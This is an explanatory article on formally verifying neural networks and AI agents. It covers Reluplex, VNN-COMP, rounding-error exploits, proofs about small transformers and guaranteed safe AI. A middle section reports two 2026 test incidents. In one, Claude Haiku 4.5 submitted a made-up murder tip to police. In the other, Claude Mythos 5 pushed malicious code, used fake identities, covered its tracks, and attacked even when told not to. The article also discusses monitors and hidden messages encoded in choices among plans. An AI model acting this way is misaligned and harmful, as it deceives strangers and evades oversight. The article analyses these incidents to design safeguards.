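Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs can require 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 ReLUs in one ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many for any computer to check.

In practice, most splits are unnecessary. The bounds on the inputs often fix a ReLU's sign, as they did for a + b, and a good bound can settle a whole group of cases at once. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may break some ReLU equations, repairs them one by one, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. For the property about distant, slow intruders, the deepest chain averaged 47 splits.

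No such trick is likely to work for every network. Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here, checking a proposed input only requires running the network on it.

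To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they build networks that represent logic puzzles. Suppose p, q and r are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The condition "p or q or r" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which equals 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. A puzzle with n such conditions has a solution exactly when some input makes all n of these outputs add up to n. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, and with them every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible.

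Unlike the problems covered by Rice's theorem, this one can always be solved in principle, but the time the solver needs in the worst case probably grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The first four apply to most or all of the 45 networks, and the other six each apply to one network.

| Property | Networks where it held | Networks where it failed | Timed out | Total time for the settled cases |
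|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: the "clear of conflict" score is below the limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 hours |
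| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | none settled |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Other checks for consistent advice | 1 for each | 0 | 0 | 83 hours |

When property 2 failed, the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so if that advice was to turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 failed because the solver found an input where the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

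General-purpose solvers did much worse. Z3 solved none of eight simpler problems about these networks within four hours each, while Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds.

### VNN-COMP 2026

Verification tools have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that thirteen tools entered this year. One benchmark has 186 cases from ACAS Xu, including tests of properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Three tools settled every case within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving the property in 139 and finding violations in 47. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 networks for which it proved property 1. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a graphics processor.

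The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with straight-line bounds like those in the small example, and handles many cases in parallel. Splitting matters a lot. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that uses the same kind of bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu cases in which the property holds.

| Tool | Score in the main track (maximum 2,400) | Cases settled, of 3,373 | Penalties |
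|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code. It received no penalties in testing, but that doesn't prove its code is correct, and every proof it produces relies on that code.

The organisers can also catch false claims of violations more reliably than false claims of proof. They check a claimed violation by running the network on the tool's counterexample. When a tool claims that a property holds, they usually don't know the true answer, so they can penalise the claim only if another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 cases involving small image-recognition transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases where a standard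 attack could find a counterexample. ACT's result may be impressive or may contain mistakes, and the organisers can't tell which. ACT did receive penalties on other benchmarks.

Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, much as a proof assistant's kernel checks proofs.

### Network sizes and kinds of property

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million.

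| Network | Parameters | Property | Best undisputed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The flight stays stable | All 80 cases settled |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice stays within given bounds | All 186 settled |
| Image-recognition transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives small changes to the image | 123 of 200 settled |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 settled |
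| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to some or all pixels | All 18 settled |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its cases change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs with a fixed sign. The transformer benchmark also leaves out the easy cases.

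Another reason transformers are harder to verify is that they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If q and k each range from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives their product the same range. But if q and k are always equal, the product is a square and can't be negative. Splitting on signs, which turned the small ReLU network into a pair of linear formulas, doesn't make a product linear.

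All of these properties concern a network on its own. A related competition, which Sasaki and colleagues report on, covers whole systems in which a network controls something over time. For ACAS Xu, proving that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead doesn't prove that an aircraft following its advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a formal model of how both aircraft move.

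### Local robustness

About half of the main benchmarks ask for some form of local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input that differs from x by at most δ in each number:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i ⟹ answer(x′) = answer(x)

For a photograph, this could mean that changing every colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255 never changes the label. The researchers' interest began when Szegedy and colleagues discovered that even very accurate networks can change their answer when an image is altered in a way that a person can't see, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts.

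Robustness is popular partly because it is easy to state. To prove that a network recognises every stop sign, someone would have to define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Local robustness avoids this by checking whether the network gives slightly altered versions of an image the same answer as the original. The same formula works for any classifier, and researchers can generate thousands of cases automatically.

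Local robustness is also easier to prove than a property of all inputs, because many ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout a small region. On one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

A network can satisfy the formula and still be wrong, for example if it labels a stop sign and every nearby image as a speed limit. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved that the label stays the same. For one image classifier in Ladner and colleagues' report, ordinary accuracy was 83.5% and certified accuracy was 66.0% for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Certified accuracy covers only small regions around the test images, while the ACAS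 Xu properties cover every situation within broad bounds.

### Rounding errors

The proof that y is never negative treated a and b as real numbers, with unlimited precision. Most tools make the same assumption about the networks they verify, but computers round the result of almost every step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent the exact answer. The order of the steps can therefore change the result:

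(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both equal 1 in real arithmetic. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this. For example, a network could contain the sum above and behave well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. A proof in real arithmetic covers only the good behaviour. Their networks detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its calculations, and they fooled every verifier tested.

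This is mainly a danger when the network comes from someone untrustworthy, but ordinary networks can have problems too. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct images that exploit rounding errors to get past a verifier. It recommends that verifiers account for rounding in both their own calculations and the network's. Reluplex also rounds its calculations. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and corrects it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

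Rounding also complicates the scoring at VNN-COMP. A counterexample has to satisfy the input bounds exactly, but the network's output may miss the forbidden range by up to 0.0001. When the output misses by no more than that, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, and so can a tool that reports a proof of the property, even though the two results contradict each other.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's mathematical description. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, with known answers, for testing tools that do this. A proof about compiled instructions, like the proofs for the open-source libraries, could also cover rounding, because the description of the processor specifies how it rounds.

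### Compact proofs for small transformers

Language models are transformers, and researchers have proved properties of some very small transformers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to output the largest of K numbers, then proved lower bounds on how often the models answer correctly.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. If there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4, that takes about 17 million runs, which is feasible. If K is 20, it takes more than 10³⁶. A shorter proof needs an explanation of how the network works. Suppose the network puts most of its attention on the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can then set a lower bound on that attention and an upper bound on how much the other numbers can disturb the output, without trying every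 combination.

Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 separate training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave better bounds. The main obstacle was the network behaviour that the explanation left out. If ten unexplained parts could each reduce the score of the right answer by 0.1, the proof has to allow for a total reduction of 1, even if their effects mostly cancel out in practice. Larger networks have many more unexplained parts.

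According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later work extended the method to transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related operations. These are still toy tasks, and the paper identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck. To avoid this, it explores using crosscoders, which break down a network's activity into features shared between layers.

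### Partial results for GPT-2

Formal verification can handle a larger network if the claim is much narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Attention heads are the parts that determine how much each word draws on the others. Among other things, the paper tries to prove that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the input changes slightly.

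The method uses the fact that a head's weights always add up to 1. Suppose the bounds on three weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The bounds alone would allow the first and second weights to both be 0.5, so the first might not be the largest. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so every weight must be at its lower limit, and the first is larger than the second by 0.2.

Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences containing a repeated name, allowing every number in the words' internal representation to change by up to 0.0005. They could prove that one head's main target stayed the same under these changes in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. Examining single sentences had not revealed this difference.

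These changes are tiny. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. The guarantee covers the original sentence and nearby points that don't correspond to any text, so it wouldn't apply if someone replaced one word with a synonym.

Their results for the whole of GPT-2 are also not full proofs. The method needs a limit on one error term, but the proven limit is very loose, so in practice the researchers estimate the error from samples and double it. They searched for counterexamples in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model and found none. This is good evidence, but the true error could still be larger somewhere. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. An attack had failed to break 90.9% of the same cases, so the method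 may have failed to certify more than half of the cases where the claim was true. The largest current language models have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

### Properties without a formula

If computers became fast enough to settle any formula about any network, researchers could finish the work on ACAS Xu, because its properties are already formulas and the original table provides a reference for the right advice. They still couldn't prove that a language model is honest, because nobody has written a formula for honesty.

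Even a narrow honesty requirement is difficult to specify, such as that a chatbot never denies being an AI when a user sincerely asks. The input bounds would have to include every way of asking, in every language, but exclude a user who wants help with dialogue for a play, and the output bounds would have to include every way of denying it. A general definition of honesty would also have to refer to what the model believes, and there is no agreed way to express that in terms of its parameters and internal activity.

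Researchers can instead prove something about a simpler stand-in. A VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP includes questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, since recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. It also has a separate set of medical questions. Each question was reworded, and a language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains all the versions of one question. The property to prove is that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, recognises every point in the box as that type of question.

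This is a precise formula, and the two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property for 418 boxes and finding violations in the other 662. A violation may be at a point that no real sentence produces. A proof doesn't cover a rewording that falls outside the box, and it depends on the language model that produced the numbers. It also applies only to the classifier that spots the question, so the chatbot could still give a false answer.

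Faster solvers would help verify GPT-2, but proving that it is honest would also require a formal definition of honesty, which doesn't exist. Even with a perfect definition, current tools couldn't prove that a large language model meets it. The Safeguarded AI programme proposes to verify the effects of an AI's actions instead of its internals. This avoids analysing the network but still requires a formula that defines which effects are acceptable.

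## Two incidents in July 2026 and the difficulty of writing the rule

It can be hard to write a formula for unacceptable effects, even after an act that everyone agrees was wrong. During tests in July 2026, two of Anthropic's AI models did things to strangers that nobody had asked them to do. Both incidents are well documented, which makes them useful for judging whether someone could have written a rule to prevent them.

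### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, in an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case". In it, the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the killer.

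The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. Most of these rules concern actions that a program can often detect by looking at a request. Whether a submission is destructive depends on what it means or leads to, and Anthropic left that judgement to the model. A false tip deletes nothing, but it can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

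Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that description well, because there was no obstacle.

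### Malicious code and fake accounts

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven AI models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model than Haiku 4.5, took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted.

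In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

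AISI stresses that the conditions were unusual. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and it had not told the agents to avoid contacting people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions.

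### Rules about actions

The simplest candidate rule is "send nothing to sites outside this list". If L is the list, the specification is

site(r) ∈ L for every request r.

A gate can enforce this by comparing each request with the list before sending it. The proof is short because the gate sends a request only if the comparison succeeds. The proof holds only if the agent has no other route to the internet.

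Haiku's test used randomly selected pages, so a short list of allowed sites would have blocked most of the test along with the false tip. The list might not have stopped Mythos 5 at all. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and GitHub is one of the most common places to find them. If AISI had therefore put GitHub on the list, the attack would have satisfied the specification.

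A better rule would separate reading from writing. Each web request has a method, usually GET to ask for a page or POST to send data. A gate could allow only GET requests to addresses outside the test network. This would probably have stopped both the tip and the malicious code while still allowing most downloads.

This rule has its own trusted base, because it relies on sites following the convention that a GET request changes nothing on the site. Some sites break the convention, for example with a link that unsubscribes readers as soon as they open it. The rule also causes false rejections. Git, the program that most developers use to copy code from GitHub, typically sends a POST request even for a download, so the gate would need an exception. An agent under this rule also could not book a hotel or report a bug.

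### Rules about truth

The rule "Submit only true statements" comes closer to what was wrong with the tip. To check it, a program would need a world model that includes who was on a particular street around the time of a murder, and a precise interpretation of the tip's wording. "I may have information" is almost too vague to be shown false, and "matching the description" refers to a description that didn't exist.

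An easier way to see that this tip was false is that Haiku has never been in a street, so it can't remember seeing anyone there. But enforcing a rule against invented eyewitness accounts requires software that can recognise them in ordinary prose. The best software for that is another language model, which is not a sound check.

Suppose a real witness dictated the same words to an agent and asked it to submit them. The request that reached the police site could be identical to Haiku's, and the police could lose a lead if it were blocked. A gate that checks only the request must get one of the two cases wrong, as with the airline bookings that depended on the customer's consent.

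A gate that tracks where each value came from, as CaMeL does, could distinguish the two cases, because the witness's agent would be passing on the user's words, while Haiku made up its own. "Submit only text that the user supplied" is a formal rule that would have stopped the tip. But it would also prevent an agent from drafting an email, and it would let through a false tip from a lying user.

In the GitHub attack, too, the agent did things programmers do every day. It opened accounts, proposed changes to other people's code and commented on proposals. These actions were harmful because the code was malicious and the people supporting it did not exist. A rule limiting an agent to one registered account would have stopped the fake supporters and barely hindered ordinary work, but the agent could still have submitted the malicious code from that account.

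Rules about consequences have a different problem. The rule "Cause no detective to follow a false lead" describes the harm directly. No detective followed one, because the tip went to spam, but a proof would also have to cover the case where the tip reached an inbox. That would require a formal model of what the police do with tips.

### Rules about deception

For the second incident, the obvious rule is "do not deceive the maintainer". Logic has notation for this. On one common definition, an agent A deceives a person B about a claim p if

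intends_A(believes_B(p)) ∧ believes_A(¬p),

which means that A intends B to believe p while believing that p is false. For the fake accounts, p could be "several independent people support this change". The formula is short, but a checker would have to find out what A believes and intends, and a gate sees only account names, messages and code.

Anthropic afterwards called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. Even with the whole transcript, which Anthropic had, it is difficult to establish what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer. During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

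*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this mistaken claim explained the attack. The researchers took a summary of the run from just before the agent submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 then continued the task with simulated tools, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked it direct questions about the situation.

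After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But even with all 16 additions, it went on to attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the developer, not from a summary, so the result may not apply to ordinary instructions.

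A checker that relied on the model's answers would conclude that the model knew the maintainer was real, while one that relied on its reasoning during the task might conclude the opposite. The wording of the question also matters. Six of the seven AI models in this experiment often attacked despite answering that an attack would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three.

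A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to its intentions either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

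### Five candidate rules

| Rule | Can it be stated formally? | Would it have stopped the police tip? | Would it have stopped the GitHub attack? | Ordinary work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact only sites on a list | Yes | Yes | Only if GitHub was not on the list | Research on unfamiliar sites |
| Read and download from outside sites, but send nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bookings, bug reports, requests for support |
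| Send outsiders nothing until a person approves the exact text | Yes, but not that the person judges well | Probably | Probably | None outright, but every message has to wait |
| Submit only true statements | No | Yes, if a checker could apply it | The fake identities, but not the code | Fiction, or made-up data to test a form |
| Deceive nobody | Only if belief and intention are left undefined | Probably, if a checker could apply it | Yes, if a checker could apply it | Authorised exercises, such as fake phishing emails to staff |

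### Narrow permissions and human approval

A company doesn't have to define harm to prevent most harm of this sort. It can give each agent only the permissions that its task needs and require a person to approve any contact with outsiders. For a particular message, the approval rule is

(¬sent) W approved,

where W is "weak until", so the message stays unsent unless someone approves it. A proof of this rule establishes nothing about truth or deception, and leaves those questions to the person who reads the message.

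This is a strong reply in both cases. A reviewer who saw a computer program offering an eyewitness account of a murder could reject it without a theory of truth. In AISI's test, an agent had no good reason to write to anyone outside, so a single request for approval would have been enough to warn the reviewer, who would not have had to work out what the code did.

The incident offers some support. AISI credits human review and ordinary caution with limiting the damage. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

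Approval works less well when there is a lot to approve. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the testers' already low catch rate fell further as the session went on. A coding agent rarely contacts strangers, so its reviewer would have time to read carefully. If an agent answers 1,000 customer emails a day, reviewing them at one minute each would take nearly 17 hours. The company would probably let most of them go out unread, or have a second AI model read them.

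Haiku's test would also have produced many requests for approval, since its purpose was to perform tasks on one page after another. Anthropic could have avoided these requests by running the test on copies of web pages, where submitted forms would not reach the real sites. The results would have been a little less realistic, but that seems a small drawback.

So narrow permissions and approval would probably have been enough in July, because both agents could do far more than their tasks required. They are less help with an agent whose job is to write to strangers, because the permission it needs is the one it could misuse. (Proposals to require proof before deployment face the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

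### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic had added a new gate before it discovered the tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would probably not have flagged the tip, because Haiku was meant to have internet access and was not trying to escape.

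After finding the tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is in effect an empty list of allowed sites, which is easy to enforce but prevents Anthropic from testing how Claude behaves on live websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

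AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a solution within the rules.

It is too early to tell how much training can contribute. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues. They think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test, and it might act differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

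## Safeguarded AI and the proposal to require proof before deployment

Narrow permissions help less with AI systems that balance power grids or drive cars, because these systems have to affect people to do their jobs. Some researchers propose requiring their developers to prove, before deployment, that the chance of harm is below a set limit.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach guaranteed safe AI. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety in advance, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They also argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. For comparison, about a quarter of the bridges built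 in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which is evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. Other people can check this evidence.

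The world model distinguishes this approach from most proofs about neural networks, such as those about ACAS Xu, which cover only a network's inputs and outputs.

### A limit on the probability of harm

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification. In words, it is:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, but would not have been if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

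The probability covers everything uncertain in the world model, such as the weather and equipment faults. The model runs each possible combination of these twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. An injury counts if it results from a blackout the AI caused, but not if a storm causes it in both runs.

An AI that does nothing would pass, like the deletion plan that deletes nothing. The formula also ignores the number of victims, so a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a thousand people is as acceptable as the same chance of injuring one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that other industries use a "societal risk curve", which would fix this by setting a separate limit for each size of accident.

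### How a gatekeeper works

Dalrymple calls the full arrangement a gatekeeper. AI models of roughly human ability help people write the world model and the specification. People review every change, much as programmers review code, and representatives of the people affected decide how much risk to accept.

A more powerful AI model, which nobody has to trust, then supplies a controller, the program that will run the system. Another AI model searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification. If the search finds a case where the controller fails, that case goes back into the controller's training. A small, formally verified checker accepts or rejects the certificate, and only a controller with an accepted certificate is deployed.

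Once the controller is running, a monitor compares real measurements with the world model's predictions. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The backup is necessary because some systems, such as a car at speed, can't be switched off safely.

In another version of the workflow, the verifier checks each action just before it happens. Suppose a warehouse robot is moving at 4 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away, and an AI model decides once a second whether to keep going. In the world model, the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres.

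| Distance to the wall | Distance after another second at full speed | Distance needed to stop | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 m | 4 m | Keep going |
| 6 m | 2 m | 4 m | Brake now |

The robot brakes with 6 metres left and stops 2 metres from the wall. The verifier only has to confirm that the backup could still stop the robot before the wall after the proposed action, so it doesn't need to analyse the AI model. The robot starts in a state where it can stop in time, and every permitted action leads to another such state. When the verifier can't approve an action, or runs out of time, the backup brakes. By the same reasoning as for the refund limit, the robot never hits the wall.

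A safe plan could still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, an untrusted AI model could use its choice among them to send 10 bits of information to an accomplice. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI model could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have only one solution, but a rule for breaking ties could create one.

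### Kinds of certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10.

| Level | Kind of evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Tests, from improvised to standardised and randomised | The system behaved well in the cases tried |
| 4 and 5 | Fuzzing guided by earlier results | The same, for cases more likely to cause trouble |
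| 6 and 7 | Sampling that would eventually cover every input | Full coverage, but only if the test ran forever |
| 8 | Sampling with a known rate of coverage | How much is still uncovered when the test stops |
| 9 | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | The probability in the world model is no higher than the limit |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow | The same |

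They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Level 9 is sufficient for a formal proof because people can rely on a small proof checker instead of reading the proof.

Many level 9 certificates are based on a single quantity that tracks how close the system is to danger. In a barrier certificate, this quantity starts at or below zero, is above zero in every unsafe state, and never crosses zero. For the robot, with speed v and distance d from the wall, one such quantity is

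B = v²/4 − d,

which is the stopping distance minus the distance left. B starts at 4 − 10 = −6. If the robot reached the wall while still moving, d would be 0 and B would be positive. The verifier permits only actions that keep B at or below zero. Braking leaves B unchanged, because each metre travelled reduces both the stopping distance and the distance left by one metre. So B never becomes positive.

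When chance is involved, the certificate can use a supermartingale, a quantity whose average never rises. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and can't borrow. The chance of ever reaching £10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000, since otherwise the gambler would have more than £1 on average. The certificate replaces the money with a danger score that starts at 1, never falls below 0, and is at least 10,000 in every unsafe state. If the expected score never rises while the controller is running, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is also at most 1 in 10,000.

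For many complex systems, people can't realistically find a suitable score by hand, but an AI model can train a neural network to calculate one. The checker doesn't need to assume that the network is correct, but it must confirm that the conditions hold in every state. The number of cases to check can grow very quickly, as in other proofs about neural networks.

### When the world model is wrong

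Suppose someone has just mopped the warehouse floor, and the brakes now slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. The robot now needs 8 metres to stop but still starts braking 6 metres from the wall, so it hits the wall at 2 metres per second. The certificate was correct, but the world model described a dry floor. A monitor might not help, because it would detect the weak braking only after the robot had started to brake. The slip limit on a Mars rover has the same weakness.

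The effect on the overall guarantee can be large. Suppose a certificate limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If the model is wrong, the certificate gives no protection, so the only safe assumption is that harm could be certain:

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The overall limit is about 1%, or 10,000 times the certified figure. A better certificate barely changes it.

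| Certified limit on harm | Chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.0002% |

These limits are worst cases. If a wrong world model led to harm in only 1 of 1,000 cases, the total in the first row would be about 11 in a million. But someone would have to justify the 1 in 1,000 figure, and the certificate provides no evidence for it.

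The 1% figure also needs evidence. As with the rover drives, supporting it from experience would take about 300 comparable world models in a row without a serious error. Even then, the figure might not hold for a very capable AI system. Such a system searches for plans that look good in the world model, and some plans look good only because the model is wrong, so the system is more likely to pick a plan affected by the model's errors than someone choosing plans at random.

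Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for systems that run for a long time. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system certified for n steps meets its specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the system makes one decision per second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day, 54.6% for a week and practically zero for a year.

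One proposal is to certify a system for a limited period and shut it down safely unless it passes verification again. This helps if each new verification uses what people have learned since the last one. Otherwise, 168 consecutive one-hour certificates guarantee no more than one week-long certificate.

AI models can learn world models from data, but accurate predictions aren't enough to support a safety claim. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. This is only a correlation, and an engineer needs to know what happens to a particular car when visibility drops or its sensors become less reliable. Zou adds that learned models usually leave out the assumptions and operating limits that a safety claim depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues put a trained simulator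 that nobody can interpret at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited at level 3.

### Dickson's objection and two replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that proofs apply to symbols, while no one has a complete set of rules for the physical world or complete data about its current state. One of his examples is the landing of the Perseverance rover. JPL's engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the landing fail. The proof covered only the software, which by one estimate accounts for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission.

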